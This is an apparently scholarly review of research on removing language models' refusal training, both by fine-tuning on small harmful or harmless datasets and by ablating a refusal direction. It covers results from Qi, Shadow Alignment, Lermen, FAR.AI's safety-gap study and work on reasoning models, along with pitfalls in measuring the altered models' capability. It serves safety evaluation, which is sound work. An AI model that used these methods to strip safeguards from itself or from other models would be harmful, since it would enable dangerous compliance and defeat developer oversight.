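If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the correction has rank 8, then B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained values as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions, here 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536. The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 values, so LoRA trains about 0.4% as many.

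B starts at zero, so training begins with the unaltered model. The trained correction depends on only eight directions of the matrix's input and changes only eight directions of its output. Making ablation permanent in the weights applies a correction of the same form, but with rank 1, since W − r(rᵀW) equals W + BA when B = −r and A = rᵀW. However, ablation calculates its direction from average activations, while LoRA learns whatever correction lowers the loss on the training examples.

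A correction with few trained values can still have a large effect, because the model adds the correction's output on every input, including a chemistry question it would never have refused.

### From ten examples to a few hundred

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama-2-7b-Chat and used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested both models on 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer on a five-point scale. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers with the highest harmfulness score rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after training on ten harmful examples and to 91.8% after training on 100. For Llama-2, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with 100.

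An answer gets the top score only if it completely fulfills the request, so answers below the top score include partial or poor ones as well as refusals. The team also searched the answers for stock refusal phrases and words such as "illegal". By that measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 77% of requests after ten examples. The judge's scores were probably more accurate, because the word search counted full answers as refusals if they merely warned that the act was illegal. In a separate check on 400 answers, the judge and human raters agreed well on which were harmful.

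Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, found much the same in eight open-weight chat models from five organisations. They fully fine-tuned each model on 100 examples and tested it on 200 harmful questions from three subject areas absent from the training. The original models gave forbidden answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions, and the altered ones to at least 98%. Llama-2 13B also answered more than 90% of the questions in Chinese and French, although all the training examples were in English. In that model, 50 examples produced 93% compliance, and increasing the number of examples from 100 to 2,000 raised compliance only from 99.5% to 100%.

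Researchers soon did the same to larger models. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned the model with less than $200 and a single graphics processor. They withheld their dataset and its size. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the altered one refused five (0.6%). A person read every answer from the altered model to catch refusals that phrase matching had missed. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023), fine-tuning on 340 examples raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 6.8% to 94.9% in a test of only 59 requests.

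### Harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary requests and answers. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the share of answers with the highest harmfulness score from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect on each. Fine-tuning on only ten harmless conversations that presented the model as completely obedient raised the share from zero to 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and to as much as 72.1% in Llama-2.

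Fine-tuning on ordinary data therefore does not produce a usable compliant variant, because most refusals remain. But it complicates capability tests, because an evaluator who fine-tunes a model to improve its biology skills may also unintentionally weaken its refusals.

### What the capability tests found

Lermen and colleagues found no drop in their 70B model's benchmark scores. Its MMLU score went from 62% to 63%, and its HellaSwag score went from 82% to 83%. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday passage. Mixtral, another open-weight model they altered, lost 0.7 points on each test. Both tests are multiple-choice, so they did not measure how well the models write explanations.

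Yang and colleagues ran six tests covering knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning, languages, reading and common sense. The table gives percentage scores before and after fine-tuning for seven of their eight models. The average covers all six tests. BBH is a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 46.6 → 47.0 | 26.1 → 25.7 | 40.2 → 39.8 | 47.2 → 47.3 |
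| Llama-2 13B | 54.6 → 54.5 | 43.1 → 40.6 | 49.7 → 48.6 | 55.8 → 55.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 26.0 → 26.3 | 3.6 → 4.4 | 27.2 → 20.8 | 35.0 → 35.6 |
| InternLM 7B | 51.7 → 51.5 | 33.4 → 32.9 | 20.6 → 26.1 | 46.2 → 48.8 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 53.8 → 53.6 | 33.2 → 32.4 | 35.7 → 43.6 | 49.1 → 48.4 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 57.3 → 57.1 | 57.3 → 54.3 | 41.3 → 49.6 | 57.1 → 57.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 51.3 → 50.8 | 23.7 → 21.3 | 43.3 → 43.4 | 49.5 → 48.5 |

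The authors conclude that the models mostly kept their abilities, and the average scores support this, but scores on individual tests changed more, in both directions. Baichuan 2 7B gained 7.9 points on BBH and lost 6.3 on a test of physical common sense, so its average barely moved. GSM8K scores fell in six of the seven models. If training had no real effect on arithmetic, six or more of the seven scores would fall by chance about one time in sixteen, so there may have been a small loss.

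The gains on BBH are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training had held back the models' ability and that fine-tuning restored it. But BBH marks an answer correct only if it exactly matches the expected text, so the models may simply have started writing their answers in the expected form.

GPT-4's scores fell slightly on four of the five tests that Zhan and colleagues ran: by 0.7 points on MMLU, 1.9 on a collection of human exams, 2 on GSM8K and 3 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. The exception was TruthfulQA, where the team measured only whether answers were informative, not whether they were true. The GSM8K result is weak evidence that the model kept its arithmetic ability, because the original GPT-4 scored only 37%. Yang and colleagues got 43.1% from the much weaker Llama-2 13B, so this version of the test evidently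 elicited little of GPT-4's ability.

The clearest losses came on MT-Bench, where a judge model scores written answers to varied requests from 1 to 10. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples, to 6.68 after training on Alpaca, and to 6.62 after training on the ten conversations about obedience. The last two scores are about the same as Llama-2-13b-chat's. Training on harmful examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo more compliant than the obedience conversations did, and reduced its ability less. Yang and colleagues, who also had GPT-4 compare written answers to ordinary requests, saw no obvious decline in their own models, so such a loss is not inevitable.

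On seven legal tasks, the GPT-3.5 Turbo model trained on 100 harmful examples improved on the three with free-form answers and did worse on the four with yes/no or multiple-choice answers. Its score on one of those four, a legal causality task, fell from 70.9% to 59.8%. Bowen and colleagues later saw almost the reverse in small Llama models, whose multiple-choice scores held while their open-ended scores fell. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a stable score in one format means a stable score in the other.

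The four studies used different tests, so the losses they report are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common standard. It covers 21 open-weight models and nine ways of altering them, and measures both harmful compliance and general capability, using tests such as StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

### Why a few examples are enough

Among the models in Yang and colleagues' study, those with disclosed figures had been safety-trained on 70,000 to 200,000 examples. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of how fine-tuning on 100 examples could undo this: safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

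Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In ordinary writing, text that begins this way usually goes on to decline, so to refuse, the model needs to learn little more than the opening. In a test of this, starting the base model's answers with an apology and the words "but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. The KL divergence between the base and chat models' token probabilities on the same harmful answers was also large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

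A model's probability of giving a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × …

If safety training cuts the probability of a helpful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 and changes nothing else, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, but the model can still complete it as well as before once it has produced that token.

If an evaluator fine-tunes the model on that answer, the first token contributes −log 0.001 ≈ 6.9 to the loss, while a later token with probability 0.9 contributes only about 0.1. Training raises the raw score behind each token's probability in proportion to 1 − p, so it pushes hardest on the first token, which safety training had suppressed. The factor is 0.999 for that token and 0.1 for the later one.

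The measurements fit this account. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the first few tokens had the highest loss and their probabilities changed most. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and constrained later tokens much less. The rate reached only 4.6%, against 88.9% without the penalty. The model still learned ordinary tasks nearly as well with the penalty as without it, so the penalty had not just stopped it from learning.

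If this is right, fine-tuning hardly changes the behaviour that produces most of a compliant answer, which would help explain the steady MMLU scores. But the study covered only early Llama and Gemma models, and developers can train refusals to extend further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppresses harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. A model trained this way might need more extensive fine-tuning before it complied, with more risk to its other abilities.

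Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. One common theory is that a few unusual examples push the weights in directions that conflict with safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested this by training separately on the examples with the most conflict, those with the least, and a random selection. All three weakened safety to a similar degree. The paper proposes that the model still represents danger internally, but that changes in its later layers stop this from leading to a refusal. If so, fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the model's understanding of hazardous subjects largely in place.

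*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that training can start in a direction that doesn't affect safety and still curve towards the weights that safety depends on. It predicts that the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the damage by 16. Such growth could only hold early in training. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca for longer, its rate of top-scoring harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 23.0%. They thought this was probably because overfitting had made its answers worse.

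### How fine-tuning lowers measured ability

Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the example answers, including their length, tone and mistakes. If the examples are all three sentences long, a model that could have worked through a problem in ten steps may learn to stop after three. It would still pick the right option on a multiple-choice test but would score lower when a judge graded its written answers.

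Long training examples can also do damage. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned base models on public collections of requests and answers. Models trained on long, detailed answers learned to write at length even on subjects they knew little about, and they invented facts to do so. When the researchers trained a model on simplified versions of the same answers, it invented less. To an evaluator, the invented facts look like a loss of knowledge, although the model might have given a correct short answer.

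Training can also overwrite skills, because the same weights serve many tasks and the loss does not penalize getting worse at tasks missing from the examples. Ghosh and colleagues found that full fine-tuning changed token probabilities throughout each sentence, while LoRA mostly changed how sentences began. Fully fine-tuned models made more errors, and the wrong details often came from training examples on similar subjects. Models trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples gave more factual answers than models fully fine-tuned on 52,000 or 326,000. Because the amount of data differed as well as the method, this comparison does not isolate the benefit of LoRA.

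These experiments started from base models, whereas an evaluator making a compliant variant starts from a chat model with careful post-training. Fine-tuning can do more damage there, because poor examples can replace some of that training with something worse. Meta's own chat version of Llama-2 7B outperformed every version that Ghosh and colleagues trained. Qi, Zeng and colleagues were not surprised that fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's MT-Bench score, since OpenAI's post-training had used better data and human feedback.

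### How much results vary between runs

In 2023 the groups generally reported one altered version of each model for each dataset. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much the outcome depends on chance. They trained a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on harmless data from Alpaca and Dolly, repeating each run with five random seeds, which determine random parts of training such as the order of the examples. They tested 150 checkpoints in all, each on 440 unsafe requests.

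In the most extreme case, compliance among Llama models trained on the same data for the same time ranged from 73% to 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this variation came from the training and some from sampling, the random choice of tokens as a model writes. When the team tested a single checkpoint repeatedly, the model could refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. Fine-tuned models varied more than the originals.

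Variation of this size would matter in a capability test. If a model is right on 60% of the questions it answers, it would score 44% with 73% compliance and 49% with 82% compliance, even though its ability is the same.

The results of deliberate compliance fine-tuning probably vary less from seed to seed, because a model that already answers nearly everything has little room to change. In three runs on harmful examples, Qi, Panda and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.2 points around a mean of 88.9%. Fraser and colleagues did not test capability, so their results do not show how much knowledge and reasoning vary between seeds. Until someone measures that for a given model, an evaluator who has trained only one copy cannot tell whether a one-point fall on MMLU is a real loss.

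The team also had the Llama model write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on them. Its refusals weakened far less than after training on the original answers, so the earlier weakening came mostly from the content of those answers rather than from fine-tuning.

OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, complied with fewer unsafe requests after training on the same harmless datasets. The fine-tuning service's log also recorded a safety evaluation of each model before its release. Fraser and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service. An evaluator who now uses such a service cannot rely on the 2023 results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and has to check whether the trained model still refuses.

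## Both methods on the same models: FAR.AI's safety gap study

Arditi and colleagues compared ablation with fine-tuning in only one model. In July 2025 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, published a much larger comparison, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, which applied both methods to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Neither method changed the models' multiple-choice scores much, but fine-tuning made their written answers noticeably worse and ablation mostly did not.

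### What the researchers compared

The team started with eleven released chat models, six from the Llama family and five from Qwen. They used LoRA to fine-tune each one on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. To represent a developer who weakens refusals by accident, they also trained versions on 50 or 1,000 examples from a public dataset after removing every unsafe answer. Many of the remaining answers were refusals of harmful requests.

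FAR.AI ablated the models using Arditi and colleagues' method and made the edit permanent in the weights. This worked in nine of the eleven models. Llama 3.1 405B was too large for the team's eight GPUs at normal precision. They wrote separate code to fine-tune a compressed copy but could not ablate it. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, they found no direction that both clearly separated refused from answered requests and could be removed without changing the model's output on harmless ones. The comparison therefore lacks ablated versions of the smallest and largest models.

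The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP by comparing the probabilities that the model's first token would be A, B, C or D and recording the most likely letter as its answer. Suppose the first token has a 0.90 probability of being "I", the start of a refusal, a 0.05 probability of being B, and lower probabilities of being A, C or D. The test records B. A model can therefore get a full score on questions that it would refuse if it generated a response.

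To measure compliance, FAR.AI used a language model to write open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and kept the 1,111 that a safety classifier did not label safe. The StrongREJECT grader then scored whether each answer complied. The question set has no reference answers, partly because publishing them would be dangerous, so this test does not show whether a compliant answer is correct.

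Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the quality of answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. According to the researchers' summary of the work, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), these ratings did not depend on whether an answer was true.

### Multiplying accuracy by compliance

Dombrowski and colleagues combine the first two measurements into one number:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × compliance rate on open questions

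Suppose a large model that answers 85% of WMDP questions correctly complies with 4% of dangerous requests when released and 95% after someone removes its refusals. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.85 × 0.04 = 0.034 before the removal and 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.8075 after it. The researchers call the difference, about 0.77, the safety gap.

In the study's measurements, Llama 3.1 405B got 85% of the biology questions right both before and after fine-tuning on the 51 examples. Its compliance on biology rose from 3% to 80%, which gives a gap of about 0.65.

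The researchers conclude that the gap widens as models grow. In the fine-tuned Llama models, capability after removal rises steadily with size, from 0.33 at 1 billion parameters to 0.68 at 405 billion. But the gap is less regular, because it also depends on how often the released model refused. Llama 3.3 70B has a smaller gap on biology than Llama 3.1 8B (0.49 against 0.53), since the released 70B model already answered 18% of the dangerous questions. Qwen 2.5 0.5B has a negative gap because it answered 74% of the biology questions as released and only 51% after fine-tuning, and its accuracy also fell. A small gap can therefore mean that a model knows little or that it rarely refused before fine-tuning. Capability after removal is a better measure of what a model could do.

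### Stable knowledge scores, worse answers

The table gives percentages for each model as released, after ablation, and after fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples.

| Model | WMDP biology: released / ablated / fine-tuned | Answer quality: released / ablated / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57 / 56 / 57 | 80 / 81 / 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66 / 66 / 67 | 89 / 87 / 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 / 74 / 73 | 93 / 92 / 70 |
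| Llama 3.1 70B | 83 / 82 / 82 | 96 / 95 / 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 / 82 / 82 | 97 / 98 / 84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85 / – / 85 | 97 / – / 92 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51 / – / 45 | 69 / – / 55 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67 / 65 / 67 | 87 / 82 / 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75 / 74 / 75 | 93 / 93 / 88 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81 / 81 / 82 | 95 / 94 / 88 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84 / 84 / 84 | 97 / 97 / 89 |

The models' knowledge of biology barely changed under either method, except in the smallest Qwen model. Results were similar on the chemistry and cybersecurity parts of WMDP.

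Fine-tuning reduced answer quality more than ablation did. Across the nine models that received both treatments, the average loss was about 14 points from fine-tuning and about 1 from ablation. The paper describes the typical loss from fine-tuning in the Llama family as 10 to 30 points, and its detailed results for the 51 examples range from 5 to 23. The largest loss from ablation was 5 points, in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. With only 100 trivia questions, a 5-point difference could be chance, but a consistent difference across nine models is unlikely to be.

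Ablation may still have side effects that the stable quality scores here didn't capture. The judge didn't assess whether answers were true, so a fluent answer that named the wrong composer could get full marks. The scores are therefore compatible with the drop on TruthfulQA that other researchers found after ablation.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also lowered answer quality, by 6 to 19 points. It raised compliance far more than Qi, Zeng and colleagues had seen with Alpaca. The Llama models with at least 3 billion parameters then answered 60% to 86% of the dangerous biology questions. Some knowledge scores fell too. After training on the 1,000 harmless examples, Qwen 2.5 32B dropped from 61% to 53% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and the 72B model dropped from 63% to 54%. WMDP has almost 2,000 cybersecurity questions, so chance doesn't plausibly explain these drops. An evaluator who fine-tunes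 on harmless text can't assume that the model's knowledge scores will stay the same.

### Why fine-tuning may have done more damage

The training answers are a likely cause. The samples that Dombrowski and colleagues print from their 51 examples are short and chatty, and each ends by asking the user for more information instead of giving a full answer. A model that learned this style might respond poorly to trivia questions it could otherwise answer. Ghosh and colleagues found that models copy the style of their training examples, which would fit this explanation. The harmless dataset also contains many brief answers.

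Dombrowski and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, they compared ablation with fine-tuning on rather weak examples, and better examples could remove part of the difference. The results still matter to evaluators, because someone in a hurry would use a small set of quickly written answers. But the results are weaker evidence that fine-tuning is inherently more damaging than ablation.

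The effect of model size is similarly uncertain. The researchers report that larger models lose less quality, with the loss in the Llama family falling from 22 points at 1 billion parameters to 5 at 405 billion. But Llama 3.1 8B lost the most of any model, and in the Qwen family the smallest loss was at 7 billion parameters, not at 72 billion. The team also adjusted the training separately for each model and used a different set-up for the largest one, so size was not the only thing that varied. It is reasonable to expect less damage in a very large model, but that is not a good reason to skip the check.

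### What the product leaves out

Neither factor in the product measures the quality of the model's written answers. WMDP accuracy depends on the probabilities the model gives the four answer letters at a single point, and the compliance rate depends mostly on whether the model complies with a request. A model can therefore lose much of its ability to explain something without lowering either score.

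The invented model with 85% accuracy and 95% compliance shows how far this could inflate a result. If the alteration left it able to write a usable answer only 60% of the time when it complies, it would give usable answers to 57% of dangerous questions (0.95 × 0.60) and correct answers to even fewer. Multiplying accuracy by compliance would still give 0.81.

*TamperBench* reports a real case of the same kind. It searched for the training settings that gave the highest StrongREJECT score, regardless of any other effect on the model. With full fine-tuning, this search produced a version of Qwen3-8B that scored as highly harmful but had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro (guessing among the ten options gives about 10%). *TamperBench* concludes that such a model would probably be of little use to an attacker, so its main comparison counts an alteration only if the model kept at least 90% of its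 original MMLU-Pro score.

The product can also be too low. Fine-tuned and ablated versions of Llama 3.1 8B had almost identical WMDP scores in biology, but the fine-tuned one complied with 73% of the dangerous questions and the ablated one with 98%. Their products are 0.53 and 0.73, so someone who had made only the fine-tuned version would have underestimated the original model's capability. Part of the shortfall may come from the quality loss, because StrongREJECT considers how specific and convincing an answer is, and a vague reply might not count as compliance. The published averages do not separate vague replies from refusals.

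Reading off the first letter also has a drawback, because the model gets no chance to work through a problem before it chooses. This matters little for factual questions, but on questions that take several steps, a model that could reason its way to the right answer may be marked wrong.

Dombrowski and colleagues call their number only a proxy. They note that it multiplies accuracy on benign questions by compliance on dangerous ones, so it overstates what a model can do if the model is worse at dangerous questions than at benign ones. Such overstatement seems quite likely for work that requires a long procedure or practical troubleshooting. The researchers would have preferred realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be a serious security risk.

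### Asking for a letter suppresses refusal

Released models rarely refuse WMDP questions, both because the questions are mild, which is the usual explanation, and because of their format. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave WMDP questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B in two forms: the usual multiple-choice form, with an instruction to reply with only a letter, and an open form, with the options removed and the question reworded where necessary. They asked Llama each open question ten times and Qwen eight times.

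Llama refused about 10% of the time on the open questions and Qwen about 1%. The models refused almost none of the questions in multiple-choice form, even those that Llama had refused in most of its open attempts. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) found a related weakening of refusal across 14 models when every option was unsafe and none allowed the model to decline.

Epifantsev and colleagues then tested multiple-choice prompts with and without the instruction to give only a letter. They used 154 questions that Llama had mostly refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. Without the instruction, the probability that Llama would start with "I", which nearly always began a refusal, was about 0.5. Adding the instruction cut that to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three different wordings of the instruction had the same effect,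 and it made no difference whether it came in the system prompt or in the user's message. So the letter-only instruction, rather than the list of options by itself, suppressed refusal.

The researchers used a tuned lens, a tool that estimates the model's next token from each layer's activations. On open questions that Llama tended to refuse, the refusal token became gradually more likely from about layer 11. On multiple-choice questions, the correct letter became much more likely between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal token stayed close to zero throughout. The activations were also less aligned with the refusal direction on multiple-choice questions. At layer 11, their cosine similarity with it was 0.11 to 0.12 on the refused open questions and less than 0.04 on the same questions in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless text.

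They also tried to show that choosing a letter competes with refusing. In Llama, they switched off the ten attention heads (parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and that of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers had neither effect. The effect in Llama was small, and refusal did not return in Qwen, so the evidence about the mechanism comes mostly from one 8-billion-parameter model.

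In a control experiment, removing the refusal direction from Llama's activations left its choice of letters essentially unchanged but lowered its tendency to refuse the open questions. This helps explain why WMDP scores hold steady after ablation, since the model makes little use of that direction when it answers with a letter. A steady score is therefore weak evidence that the edit did no damage, because damage would more probably appear in long answers to hazardous questions, where the direction is normally active.

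Multiplying accuracy by compliance assumes, as SecureBio's refusal correction does, that a model knows the answers to questions it refuses about as well as the answers to others. The study gives this assumption some support. In both models, the multiple-choice score was roughly the same for questions they refused in open form and questions they never refused, with no significant correlation between refusal and score. The finding covers only WMDP's fairly mild questions, so it may not hold for more dangerous ones.

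### What a multiple-choice score can establish

A steady WMDP score is still informative, because the test detects missing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about hazardous biology filtered out. The ordinary model got 53% of WMDP's biology questions right, and the one with the strictest filter got 40%. The changes of one or two points after ablation are small compared with that 13-point difference. An alteration that erased much of a model's knowledge of biology would probably show up in the score.

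The useful range of scores is narrower than 0 to 100%, however, because random guessing gives 25%, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gives 46%. When they showed three language models the options without the questions, all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 items. Such guessing seems to draw on some familiarity with the subject, because the filtered model also did much worse than the ordinary one on those items (49% against 73%). But evaluators mean to measure a different kind of knowledge, so the team made a version without the 405 items. Another version never shows the model the options together, and instead compares the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer.

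WMDP is less informative about damage to other abilities. *TamperBench* compared changes in several tests across 48 combinations of a model and an alteration. When MMLU-Pro fell by at least a tenth, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least a tenth in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test. WMDP tended to fall too, but by less, and the researchers consider it a weak proxy when used alone. The multiple-choice format doesn't fully explain this, since MMLU-Pro is also multiple-choice. But in their set-up, the model has to write out its MMLU-Pro answer, so damage to its writing or reasoning is more likely to affect the score.

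A model scored on its written answers, rather than on the probabilities it assigns to each letter, may know the right option but fail to state it in the expected form. *TamperBench* describes a version of Llama 3 8B, hardened by other researchers against tampering, that gave no letter in 22% of its MMLU-Pro answers and scored 18%. When a judge model read the answers and gave credit for correct ones in the wrong form, the score rose to 24%. The ordinary model scored about 45%, so most of the loss was real. An evaluator who sees a compliant variant's score fall can make the same check before concluding that the variant has lost ability.

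A model's multiple-choice accuracy can even rise while it loses the ability to answer open-ended questions. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on several harmless tasks, including science questions answered with a letter and reading questions answered with yes or no. The models soon became accurate at these tasks, but some, especially Qwen models, then replied to open-ended safety questions with a single letter or other nonsense. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. On a measure like the safety gap's, such a model could appear both knowledgeable and compliant, although reading a sample of its answers would show that it could no longer write anything useful.

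## Ablation in models that reason before answering

Most of the models in the ablation studies described so far begin their answers at once. They must decide whether to refuse before writing the first word, and Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction at that point. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, and can decide at any point in it. In July 2025, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi reported in *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations* that a direction in one reasoning model predicted, during the chain of thought, whether the model would refuse. They called it the "caution" direction because it matched cautious passages in the text.

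A much expanded 2026 version of that work covers four open-weight models and also tests how ablation affects their reasoning. On hard tests of mathematics, science and logic, the ablated models usually scored lower, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. These losses are far larger than those the 2024 study found on most tests of chat models.

### How a written chain moves the decision

A reasoning model's answer depends on the prompt x and on the chain c that it has just written. Because the model samples its tokens, one prompt can lead to many different chains, and its overall chance of refusing is an average over them:

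P(refuse | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(refuse | x, c)

A model that refuses a prompt 60% of the time might have a 60% chance of refusing after any chain of thought, or 60% of its chains might always end in refusal and the rest never. The chain determines whether the model refuses only in the second case.

To tell these apart, the team collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from public test sets. For this experiment they added 500 borderline prompts, partly because GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, refused so much of the main set. Each model wrote five chains per prompt and five answers per chain. A judge model, which did not see the chains, gave every answer a StrongREJECT score from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing reply. The table compares two average standard deviations of these scores, one across all of a prompt's answers and the other across answers that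 share a chain. DeepSeek made the two R1-Distill models by training smaller models to imitate the chains of its large R1 model.

| Model | Mean score | Spread, all answers to a prompt | Spread, chain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain cut the spread by 38% to 49% in the first three models and by 93% in GPT-OSS-20B. Some of this may be a statistical effect, because five answers tend to show less spread than 25. When a model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, the smaller sample alone could cut the average spread by more than half. The reductions in the first three models are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, but GPT-OSS-20B's is too large for sample size to explain.

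For one prompt, R1-Distill-Llama wrote ten answers from each of five reasoning chains. Every answer from three chains scored 0, and every answer from the other two scored 1. The team chose prompts like this one because their outcomes varied so much, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

In R1-Distill-Llama, the first sentence of the chain of thought could determine whether the model refused. When the model was given that sentence and continued from it, two openings with almost the same meaning led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98. The same openings led to scores of 0.06 and 0.92 in R1-Distill-Qwen, which was distilled from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually.

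These chains may involve less deliberation than their length suggests. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the chain in Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and two other models. The probe predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%). Outcomes rarely changed after the first fifth of the chain. The two sets of results are consistent if the prompt largely determines the probability of refusal and the opening of the chain resolves most of the remaining uncertainty. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (2025) complicates this explanation because it describes an internal refusal signal that stays level through most of the thinking and then drops over the last few tokens.

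Refusal depends partly on the text of the chain of thought and partly on the model's activations. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 requests that R1-Distill-Llama had refused and pushed its activations away from refusal. The model complied with 39% of the requests when it had to answer from its original chain, 70% when it had no chain, and 94% when it wrote a new chain during the intervention. When it was given those new chains without the intervention, it complied with 48%.

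A permanently ablated model always writes its own chain of thought, so it most resembles the 94% condition. This also creates a risk for capability tests, because an edit that impairs the model's reasoning can affect the answer both directly and through the chain.

### What ablation did to the four models

The team computed each refusal direction by comparing cases that a model consistently refused with cases it consistently answered. Both groups came from the harmful and borderline prompts, so the direction is less likely to reflect differences in subject than one computed from harmful and harmless requests. They measured one version at the end of the prompt and another averaged over the whole chain of thought, and the two generally had low cosine similarity.

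The table gives results for the version measured over the chain of thought, which the team also used in the capability tests. A prompt counts as refused if its answers scored below 0.4 on average. The 24 hard prompts are those that all four original models always refused.

| Model | Refused, of 487 prompts | Mean score on 24 hard prompts, ablated | Unfinished outputs on the 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
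| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 38.7% → 0.4% | 0.89 | 0.3% → 2.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 29.8% → 3.9% | 0.71 | 1.8% → 2.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% → 7.5% | 0.50 | 0.5% → 2.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% → 3.5% | 0.52 | 2.4% → 4.1% |

The researchers conclude that ablation raises compliance less reliably in reasoning models than in chat models without reasoning. The results on the hard prompts support this, but on the larger set few refusals remained in any model.

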